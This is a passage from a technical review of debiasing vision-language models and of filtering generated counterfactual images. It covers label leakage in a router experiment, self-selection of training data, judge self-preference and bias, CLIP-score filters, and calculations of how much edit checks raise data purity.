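| Method | MMSD2.0 accuracy | MVSA-Multi accuracy | MVSA-Multi macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 86.74 | 69.79 | 61.15 |
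| Correction on every post | 87.68 | 71.46 | 60.68 |
| Routed correction | 88.09 | 72.58 | 61.94 |
| Full method | 88.42 | 72.08 | 62.42 |

The full method classifies about 40 more sarcasm posts correctly than the fine-tuned model and raises macro-F1 on MVSA-Multi by 1.3 points. With InternVL2.5, accuracy on MMSD2.0 also rises, from 85.76% to 86.84%, and macro-F1 on MVSA-Multi rises from 58.37% to 60.64%.

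Qwen2-VL gets most of the benefit without the experts. The routed correction is only 0.33 points behind the full method on MMSD2.0 and has higher accuracy on MVSA-Multi. The full method takes about three times as much training as the fine-tuned model, and Wu and colleagues report that a design with partly shared experts, which uses less compute, did not debias as well.

The routed correction can change a prediction only when the router sends the post for debiasing, so all of its gain comes from those posts. On MMSD2.0, the gain is about 33 posts. If the matrix above describes the same router, the router sent 176 posts for debiasing and the correction fixed a net 33 of them, or nearly one in five. That rate is high for a router that disagrees with the rules so often, which suggests that the router may be finding posts the model is likely to get wrong, whether or not their contexts count as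 harmful.

### Why the label-based result isn't a ceiling

Wu and colleagues also replaced the router's predictions with the categories computed from the true labels. This raised accuracy on MMSD2.0 to 92.40% for Qwen2-VL and 89.72% for InternVL2.5. They call these results an ideal upper bound and conclude that the router's accuracy is a major bottleneck.

The comparison is unfair to the router because anyone who knows the category and the model's three probabilities can work out the true label. Suppose the model gives "sarcastic" 0.55 on the full post and 0.80 on each context alone. If the post is sarcastic, both contexts help, and the category is "no debiasing". If it is sincere, the true label gets 0.45 on the full post and 0.20 on each context, and the category is "both".

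This holds for every post that the rules don't exclude, because changing the label always swaps "no debiasing" with "both" and "image" with "text". The experts' weights depend on the category, so information about the true label enters the final prediction. Some of the gain from 88.42% to 92.40% may reflect better routing, but the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the leaked label.

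A real router has to infer the category from the post. To do that reliably, it would often have to determine whether the post is sarcastic, which is the original task. Multi-view CLIP, an earlier sarcasm detector, reaches 85.35% on MMSD2.0, slightly below the fine-tuned Qwen2-VL. A router based on CLIP is therefore unlikely to come close to the label-based result.

Wu and colleagues attribute the router's weakness mainly to class imbalance, since few training posts need debiasing. They did not resample the data or give rare categories more weight. They propose class-balanced losses, adjusted decision thresholds, and training that penalizes serious mistakes more heavily or introduces categories in stages.

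These changes would probably help the router find more cases, and precision needn't fall much. The router for InternVL2.5 finds over three times as many text cases as the one for Qwen2-VL (42.9% against 12.7%) at nearly the same precision (29.8% against 32.0%). But the full method gained less on MMSD2.0 with InternVL2.5 than with Qwen2-VL (1.1 points against 1.7). Rebalancing also can't supply the missing label, so imbalance is probably only part of the problem.

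### Selecting training data by confidence or agreement

Other researchers have had more success with models that select their own training data. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, trained a CLIP model on 11.5 million image-text pairs from the web. The model periodically scored how well each image matched its text, and the researchers doubled the weight of the best-scoring 30% or 40%. This gave better results than weighting all the pairs equally.

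They never removed the other pairs, because a low-scoring pair may be wrong or only hard. A hard pair can stay in the data until the model has learned enough to recognise it as sound. Nicolicioiu and colleagues warn that training only on confident selections can make a model drift toward its own confident errors. For counterfactuals, this suggests giving doubtful copies less weight instead of discarding them, although a reversed label may do more harm than a badly matched caption.

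Agreement among a model's own answers is another common filter. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers a question many times, treats the most frequent answer as correct, and learns to give it more often. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) point out that this makes a popular wrong answer more popular with each round. They gave extra votes to answers that passed a check with computer code, which raised Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.8% to 20.8%.

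Without the code check, majority voting had already raised the same model's score from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME and from 32.7% to 73.0% on the easier MATH-500 problems. Selecting by a model's own votes can therefore work very well when the model is usually right, and most of these gains didn't need outside evidence.

Weak agreement is riskier. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows how a common training method amplifies it. If f is the share of answers that match the majority, the weight of each matching answer is

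weight = √((1 − f)/f)

If 24 of 32 answers agree, the weight is about 0.58. If only 4 of 32 agree, it is about 2.6, so the least reliable majorities have the strongest effect per answer. The proposed remedy rewards a majority answer only when it is clearly ahead, which resembles the rule that excludes posts within the tolerance.

Removing errors doesn't always improve training, however. In *MILES* (2026), components that choose stored instructions for a language model learn from the model's confident solutions. Training them only on correct solutions gave 60.00% accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 60.33% for all confident solutions. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) reports no gain from dropping the least confident labels for photos that can each have several, though each result comes from a single run. As with Le and colleagues' image-text pairs,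 the loss of useful examples may have cancelled the benefit of removing errors.

A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the description is correct. Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2026), in *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training*, criticise methods that keep a model's reasoning whenever its answer is right, because the reasoning may mention objects that aren't in the image. They check the description separately with outside tools and report improvements of up to 16% over ordinary self-training. Wu and colleagues' rules have a similar gap, since they assess a counterfactual by the probability of the final label without checking the description or the mask.

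### Errors shared by the generator and the judge

A model can find some of its own mistakes when asked about them directly. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photos and then asked it whether each invented object was there. When they deleted the objects the model then said were absent, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 49% to 36%. They asked only about invented objects, so the test doesn't show how many real objects the same check would delete.

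The models Wang and Lai tested rejected between 44% and 62% of their own invented objects, and a model's probability for "yes" was a good guide overall to whether an object was real. But the models answered "yes" for the remaining invented objects, with probabilities that overlapped those for real objects, so no threshold could separate the two groups.

The models' hidden states contained some information that their answers didn't. Wang and Lai trained a simple scorer on the hidden states, without human labels, and combined its ranking with the model's own answers. In 500 captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, refusing about 20% of object mentions cut the number of invented objects from 313 to 67, not counting known scoring errors, and lost 47 of 1,212 real objects. Using the model's answers alone left 84 invented objects and lost 58 real ones. Most of the improvement came from asking the model again,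 but the hidden states helped with errors that it repeated.

Models may also favour their own descriptions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models caption 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how good each model's captions were, they found that all 12 favoured their own. InternVL2.5-8B, a larger relative of one of the models that Wu and colleagues debias, had the strongest preference. Some related models also favoured each other's captions, possibly because they shared components and training data.

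The size of this effect is hard to judge because Koyama and colleagues express it in standard deviations, and a small difference in raw scores can look large if the other judges mostly agree. Results for text are mixed. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 models favoured their own text over text of equal quality, 9 favoured the other text, and 3 were close to neutral. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no detectable preference for a model's own writing, but it cites earlier evidence that judges favour predictable text, whoever wrote it. Counterfactuals are often meant to show something unpredictable, so a judge could score them lower even if it has no preference for its own work.

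When a model filters its own counterfactuals, overlooking the kinds of errors it makes when generating them is probably a bigger problem than favouring its own output. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models were worse at judging answers to questions where they had failed to improve their own answers. A model that can't correct a description may also fail to recognise a correct one.

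Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. If k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is

votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.391, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

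Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous questions, because the test included many sentences on which people disagree. The correlation could also be different for images. If it were the same, a panel of three models would provide about 1.7 independent votes. The three probabilities that Wu and colleagues' filter compares are less independent than that, because they all come from the same base model.

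## Checking counterfactuals with detectors, similarity scores and people

A model can miss its own errors, so many pipelines add an outside check, which can be a similarity score, an object detector, a second multimodal model or a person. The failures a check can catch depend largely on the information it receives.

### Scoring how well an image fits its text

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

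CLIP score = (image vector · text vector) / (length of image vector × length of text vector)

A higher score means a better match. To build COCO-Counterfactuals, Le and colleagues changed one noun in each caption and generated 100 pairs of images for each pair of captions. They dropped a pair if either image scored below 0.2 with its caption, or if the similarity between the two images was below 0.7. From the remaining pairs they chose the one with the highest directional similarity:

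directional similarity = (ΔT · ΔI) / (length of ΔT × length of ΔI)

ΔT is the difference between the vectors of the two captions, and ΔI is the difference between the vectors of the two images. Suppose the captions are identical except that one says "remote" and the other says "toy". The images differ by 0.3 in the direction of ΔT, and by 0.4 in a perpendicular direction because the child's shirt has changed too. The length of ΔI is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the directional similarity is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the shirt had stayed the same, the similarity would be 1.

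Of 24,508 caption pairs, 17,410 had at least one image pair that passed. For each of the resulting 34,820 images, annotators chose which of the two captions fit better, or answered "both" or "neither". They chose the intended caption for 79.1% of the images made from original captions, but only 67.3% of those made from altered captions. About a third of the altered images therefore failed this check, even though each came from the best-scoring of up to 100 pairs. When the altered noun was a word for people (such as "man" changed to "boy"), the error rate was roughly 45%.

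Some of these errors weren't serious. Le and colleagues examined 100 of them and found that 15 were annotators' mistakes and that in another 15 both captions fit, as with "kids" and "girls". But a counterfactual pair needs both images to be right, and the percentages above imply that this was true of 46% to 67% of pairs, depending on how often both images in a pair were wrong.

A minimum score of 0.2 is also low. In Causal-HalBench, which made swaps such as a bear for a person, the new object scored 20.6 on average, apparently on a scale of 100, before it was added to the image. The two studies use different CLIP versions and phrasing, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many images without the intended object could pass.

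### Filtering keywords that a model makes up

*What if...?* (Kim, Kim and Ro, 2024) sets both a lower and an upper limit on CLIP scores. In its method, Counterfactual Inception, a model lists keywords for things that could plausibly be in an image but aren't, and is then prompted to avoid these keywords when it answers a question about the image. The method doesn't edit the image. If a keyword describes something that is in the image, the prompt steers the model away from a true answer.

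Their filter, the Plausibility Verification Process, keeps only keywords with a CLIP score between 0.11 and 0.18. For a photo of cats, it kept "pillows" (0.165) and "orange cat" (0.169). It removed "green banana" (0.085) as too remote from the scene and "kittens cuddling on tiled floor" (0.206) as too close to it.

The filter seems to help. On 96 open questions, the 7-billion-parameter model InternLM-XComposer2 hallucinated in 29% of its answers without keywords, 36% with unfiltered keywords and 25% with filtered ones. The difference between unfiltered and filtered keywords is only 11 questions, but filtering also raised accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions by about 1.4 points in both models tested.

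The filter works less well for relations. On POPE images, it kept 68% of GPT-4V's object keywords but only 28% of its relation keywords. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that models have more trouble generating counterfactual relations than counterfactual objects. Another possible reason is that CLIP scores depend heavily on which objects a phrase names. If a photo shows a cat inside a dryer, "cat outside the dryer" is a valid counterfactual, but it may score above the filter's upper limit because it names both objects in the photo. Kim and colleagues also labelled about 2,000 keywords by hand and found that those describing the real image mostly scored above the upper limit, but they don't report error rates.

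### Checkers with the same blind spots

A filter can share the weaknesses of the model it is supposed to help. Le and colleagues had several models find the right caption for each of their images. The share of correct first choices was 51% lower than with ordinary COCO photos for BridgeTower and 57% lower for Flava, but only 21% lower for CLIP, which had selected the images. In the reverse task, CLIP had the right image among its first five choices 7% more often than with ordinary photos. They attribute this to CLIP's part in the selection.

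Many multimodal models, including LLaVA-1.5, use a version of CLIP as their vision encoder. A CLIP filter tends to remove the images that CLIP misreads, and these may be the most useful images for training such a model. The filter also can't remove an image for a flaw that CLIP doesn't detect. CLIP treats the paired images in MMVP as similar, though they differ in things like number, position or the direction something faces, which are common targets for edited counterfactuals.

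Some filters could even reward an editor for doing nothing. Liang, Wei and Zheng (2026), in *Multi-Agent Undercover Gaming*, use edited images to find out which of several models is hallucinating. They accept an image if

α × visual similarity + β × semantic similarity + γ × naturalness ≥ c

where α, β and γ are weights and c is a threshold. Both similarity terms compare the edited image with the original, so an exact copy would get the highest possible value on each. None of the three terms measures whether the editor made the change. Directional similarity is better in this respect because it compares the change in the image with the change in the text.

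### Checking where the image changed

Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, check the location of each change. Their method also tests for misattribution, because it edits whatever a model gives as the reason for its answer. If a model says that a photo shows rugby because the ball is oval, the method replaces the ball with a round one and asks again. It has seven steps:

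1. The model answers a question about an image and explains its answer.
2. A language model picks up to two visual concepts from the explanation, such as the oval shape of the ball, and writes an edit instruction for each.
3. An image editor carries out the instruction.
4. A language model reads the instruction and names the type of edit and the target object.
5. A detector (Moondream3) finds the target, and a segmentation model (SAM2) outlines it. They use the edited image if the instruction adds something, and the original if it changes or removes something. The method then enlarges the outline slightly.
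6. The method aligns the two images to correct for small shifts. It counts a pixel as changed if its colour and edges, or the structure around it, differ by more than a set amount.
7. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it have.

When an edit fails, the editor gets one more try, which rescues about 20% of the failures.

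For ordinary objects, the detector is probably less of a problem than the rule, which measures where pixels changed and not what they now show. A similar detector mostly agreed with people in the SpurLens study. If the instruction is to give a dog five legs and the language model classifies this as a change to the dog, the outline comes from the original photo, and most of the new leg falls outside it, on the grass. Too few pixels may change inside the outline, so the check could reject a good edit. The check also accepts a failed edit if the editor leaves the dog with four legs but gives it a different coat.

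The 30% limit is also loose for debiasing. A new coffee mug that covers 2% of the picture would pass, although a mug may be a cue that has to stay constant.

Two people judged 128 of the edits. The automatic check agreed with one of them on 89.8% of the edits (all but 13) and with the other on 95.3% (all but 6), while the two people agreed with each other on 86.7% (all but 17). It follows that both people disagreed with the check on the same edit at most twice, which is a good result. But Ding and colleagues don't report how many of the edits were faulty. If nearly all were sound, a check that accepted everything would have done about as well.

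### How often explanations fail the test

After each edit, a language model judges the tested model's new answer and explanation, and the tested model passes only if both fit the edited scene. The answer doesn't always have to change. A car without headlights still has tyres and a windscreen, so "car" remains correct, but the explanation can no longer mention the headlights.

Ding and colleagues ran the test on 300 questions about everyday photos, driving scenes and spatial relations. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 60% of the time, and the other five models passed between 44% and 57%. Spatial questions were the hardest, with pass rates from 22% to 43%. After a single edit, Gemini's answers were consistent 71% of the time and its explanations 61%, so it sometimes updated its answer while still citing evidence the edit had removed.

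The judge receives the edit instruction and the model's replies but not the edited image, and it is instructed to assume that every edit worked. In the rugby example, the model still answered "rugby" and described an oval ball, so the judge failed it. If the editor had left the ball oval, the same reply would have been correct, but the judge would still have failed it. The pass rate also depends on which model is used as judge and concept extractor. Gemini's pass rate fell from about 60% to 54% when GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3-235B in both roles.

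These results give good reason to doubt the cues that models name, but they don't measure misattribution alone, because a model may have named the right cause and then misread the edited picture. Passing the test is also weak evidence, since Ding and colleagues point out that it only means the test found no inconsistency.

### Asking a second model about the edit

Comparing pixels can't establish that a dog has five legs, so other pipelines ask a multimodal model. In *SafetyPairs* (2025), a language model writes roughly five yes/no questions for each edit, covering both facts that should have changed and facts that should have stayed the same. A second model answers them from the edited image, and the pipeline keeps the image only if every answer is as expected. HalluciDoctor cross-checks written descriptions in a similar way.

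Suppose the second model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. It accepts 0.95⁵ = 77% of sound edits. An edit with one fault passes only if the model gets the question about that fault wrong and the other four right, which happens 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 4% of the time. This strict filter works well for ordinary scenes, but the models Vo and colleagues tested answered only about 25% of yes/no questions about altered images correctly. If the second model answers the question about the legs with that accuracy, only 0.25 × 0.95⁴ = 20% of sound edits pass.

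The check is also limited to the details covered by the language model's questions. *XPlainVerse* (2026) describes a more open-ended check that first lists the visible differences between the two images. A judge then compares this list with the requested edit, rejects edits that are missing or only partly done, and deducts points for unrelated changes. This could detect that a lawn has become a studio floor, which questions about the dog would not cover.

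The pipeline in *DreamRealm* (2026) takes a model's hallucinated answer and edits the image to make that answer true. A multimodal model then checks that the edit worked and looks plausible. The edit must also score at least 4 out of 5 for changing as little as possible. Finally, people confirm that the image supports its new answer and none of the alternatives. For example, they would catch an image that fits two answers because a mug is both behind a laptop and to its left.

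### How well multimodal judges agree with people

*VETO* (2026) is about protecting photos against AI editing, which requires measuring how often edits succeed. Five people rated 300 edited images. Gemini agreed with the majority on 87.0% of them, and Qwen agreed on 71.9% of the 285 for which it gave usable output. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, and a measure called kappa corrects for that:

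kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini's kappa was 0.60, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. Qwen's kappa was 0.37. Pairs of people agreed 82.1% of the time, but this doesn't mean Gemini is better than a person, because the majority view of five people is more stable than one person's opinion.

How closely a model's judgments match people's can depend on the question. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges' scores with those of four people on 200 edits. On whether an edit showed what the instruction required, Gemini-3-Flash's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with people's (1 would mean the same order). On visual plausibility, the smaller Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite reached only 0.41. The difference between the two models may explain part of the gap. Another possible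 reason is that recent editing models nearly always produce plausible pictures, which leaves little difference to rank.

Details unrelated to the edit also affect judges' verdicts. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, gave five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, real edits with and without 13 irrelevant cues. A false statement that most evaluators liked an edit raised all five judges' ratings of it. Cues significantly changed a judge's agreement with people in 34 cases and lowered it in 33 of them. When Qwen3.5 compared two edits of the same photo, swapping their order reversed 60.9% of its decisions, while repeating the same question reversed 10.5%. A pipeline that picks the better of two candidates should therefore run the comparison in both orders and keep a candidate only if it wins both times.

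Some of the rating shifts that Huang and colleagues count as bias are appropriate when checking counterfactuals. Adding a small sticker to the edited image changed GPT-5.5's rating for preserved detail by almost two points out of ten, compared with about 0.9 when they repeated the question without the sticker. They count this as bias because the requested edit is still intact, but a check on counterfactuals should flag the sticker because it wasn't in the original photo.

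### When the failed edit looks better

Filtering pictures by whether they look right can remove good data and keep bad data. When the edit is meant to give a dog five legs, a judge with a strong training prior will reject a correct picture because it looks wrong, and may accept a failed edit that still shows four legs.

Yang and colleagues guard against this in their prompt by telling the judge, for edits such as a hand with six fingers, to rate only how well the picture is rendered and ignore whether such a thing could exist. Ding and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only for physically possible scenes (a firefighter may hold a cello but can't be made of water). That is reasonable for testing explanations, but it would exclude many of the pictures a model needs to unlearn a prior. Text filters can have a milder form of the same problem. Le and colleagues chose the altered caption that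 the language model GPT-2 rated most probable, which favours ordinary scenes.

A safer method is to ask the judge how many legs the dog has, without telling it the intended number, and compare its answer with the label. A judge with a strong prior will still reject many correct edits, but it will accept few failed ones, because it will answer "four" for those too. The method fails when the edit is meant to restore something usual. If the edit should give a three-legged dog a fourth leg, a judge that always answers "four" accepts every failed edit.

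### How much a check improves the data

Let s be the share of candidates that are sound, a the share of sound candidates that pass the check, and b the share of faulty candidates that pass. The share of sound images among those that remain is

purity = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

In the audit by Wang and colleagues, people accepted about 36% of the leg edits. Suppose 36% of 1,000 candidates are sound, and a check passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones. It keeps 324 sound images and 128 faulty ones, so the purity, or share of kept images that are sound, is 324/452, about 72%. The table shows the results with a second check that is equally good by itself, and with a judge biased toward ordinary pictures.

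| Check | Sound images kept | Faulty images kept | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 640 | 36% |
| One check | 324 | 128 | 72% |
| Two checks, independent errors | 292 | 26 | 92% |
| Two checks, partly shared errors | 308 | 64 | 83% |
| Two checks, identical errors | 324 | 128 | 72% |
| One judge that prefers ordinary pictures | 72 | 576 | 11% |

In the row for partly shared errors, the second check accepts 95% of the correct images and half of the faulty images that passed the first check. The judge in the last row accepts 20% of the correct images and 90% of the faulty ones, which leaves the data much worse than having no check would.

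Two judges from the same model family probably make errors that are closer to identical than to independent. The errors of a pixel comparison and a leg count should be more independent, because the two checks fail for different reasons. The second judge also shouldn't be told that the first accepted an image, since Huang and colleagues found that reports of other evaluators' approval raise ratings.

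Purity also depends on how good the candidates were. People accepted about 89% of the colour edits in the same audit, and one check with the same pass rates would raise that to 97%. For leg edits, improving the editor may help more than adding another check.

### Using people where they help most

People can check almost everything, and simple checks can be inexpensive. Le and colleagues paid $1,068.59 for 218 hours of annotation, or about three cents per image. That is under $5 an hour, so the same work would cost several times more in many countries. Their annotators also only had to choose between two captions, which is faster than comparing two photos in detail.

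A good procedure would first ask the annotator for a blind answer, as Wang and colleagues did, and then show the original photo so the annotator can look for unwanted changes. The table lists suitable checks for each of the main failures.

| Failure | Suitable check | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the original photo | A description by a person or an unrelated model | Mistakes that both models make |
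| A keyword or caption has little to do with the image | CLIP score | Wrong numbers, positions and directions |
| The editor didn't make the edit | A blind question about the edited detail | Failures that match the judge's prior |
| Something else changed | Pixel comparison outside the target, and a list of differences | Small cues, such as a mug |
| More than one label fits | People who test every answer option | Answers that nobody listed |
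| An explanation names the wrong cause | Editing the named cause and asking again | Cases where other evidence supports the same answer |

People can then label a small sample to estimate how many errors remain. If they label 200 randomly chosen images that passed and find 56 faulty, the estimated error rate is 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 34%. At the pace of Le and colleagues' annotators, about 19 seconds per label, two people could each label all 200 in roughly an hour, though harder tasks would take longer. If a sample of 100 images contains no faults, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Leg edits and colour edits need separate samples because their error rates differ so much.

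Measuring how often a check accepts failed edits doesn't require new labels. Huang and colleagues tested their own validators by changing edited regions back towards the original photo and seeing whether the validators detected the change. A simpler test is to submit the unedited photo with the new label and count every acceptance as an error. To find good edits that the check wrongly rejects, people also need to label some of the rejected images. If a judge rejects dogs that were correctly edited to have five legs, for example, those images won't appear in the accepted data.
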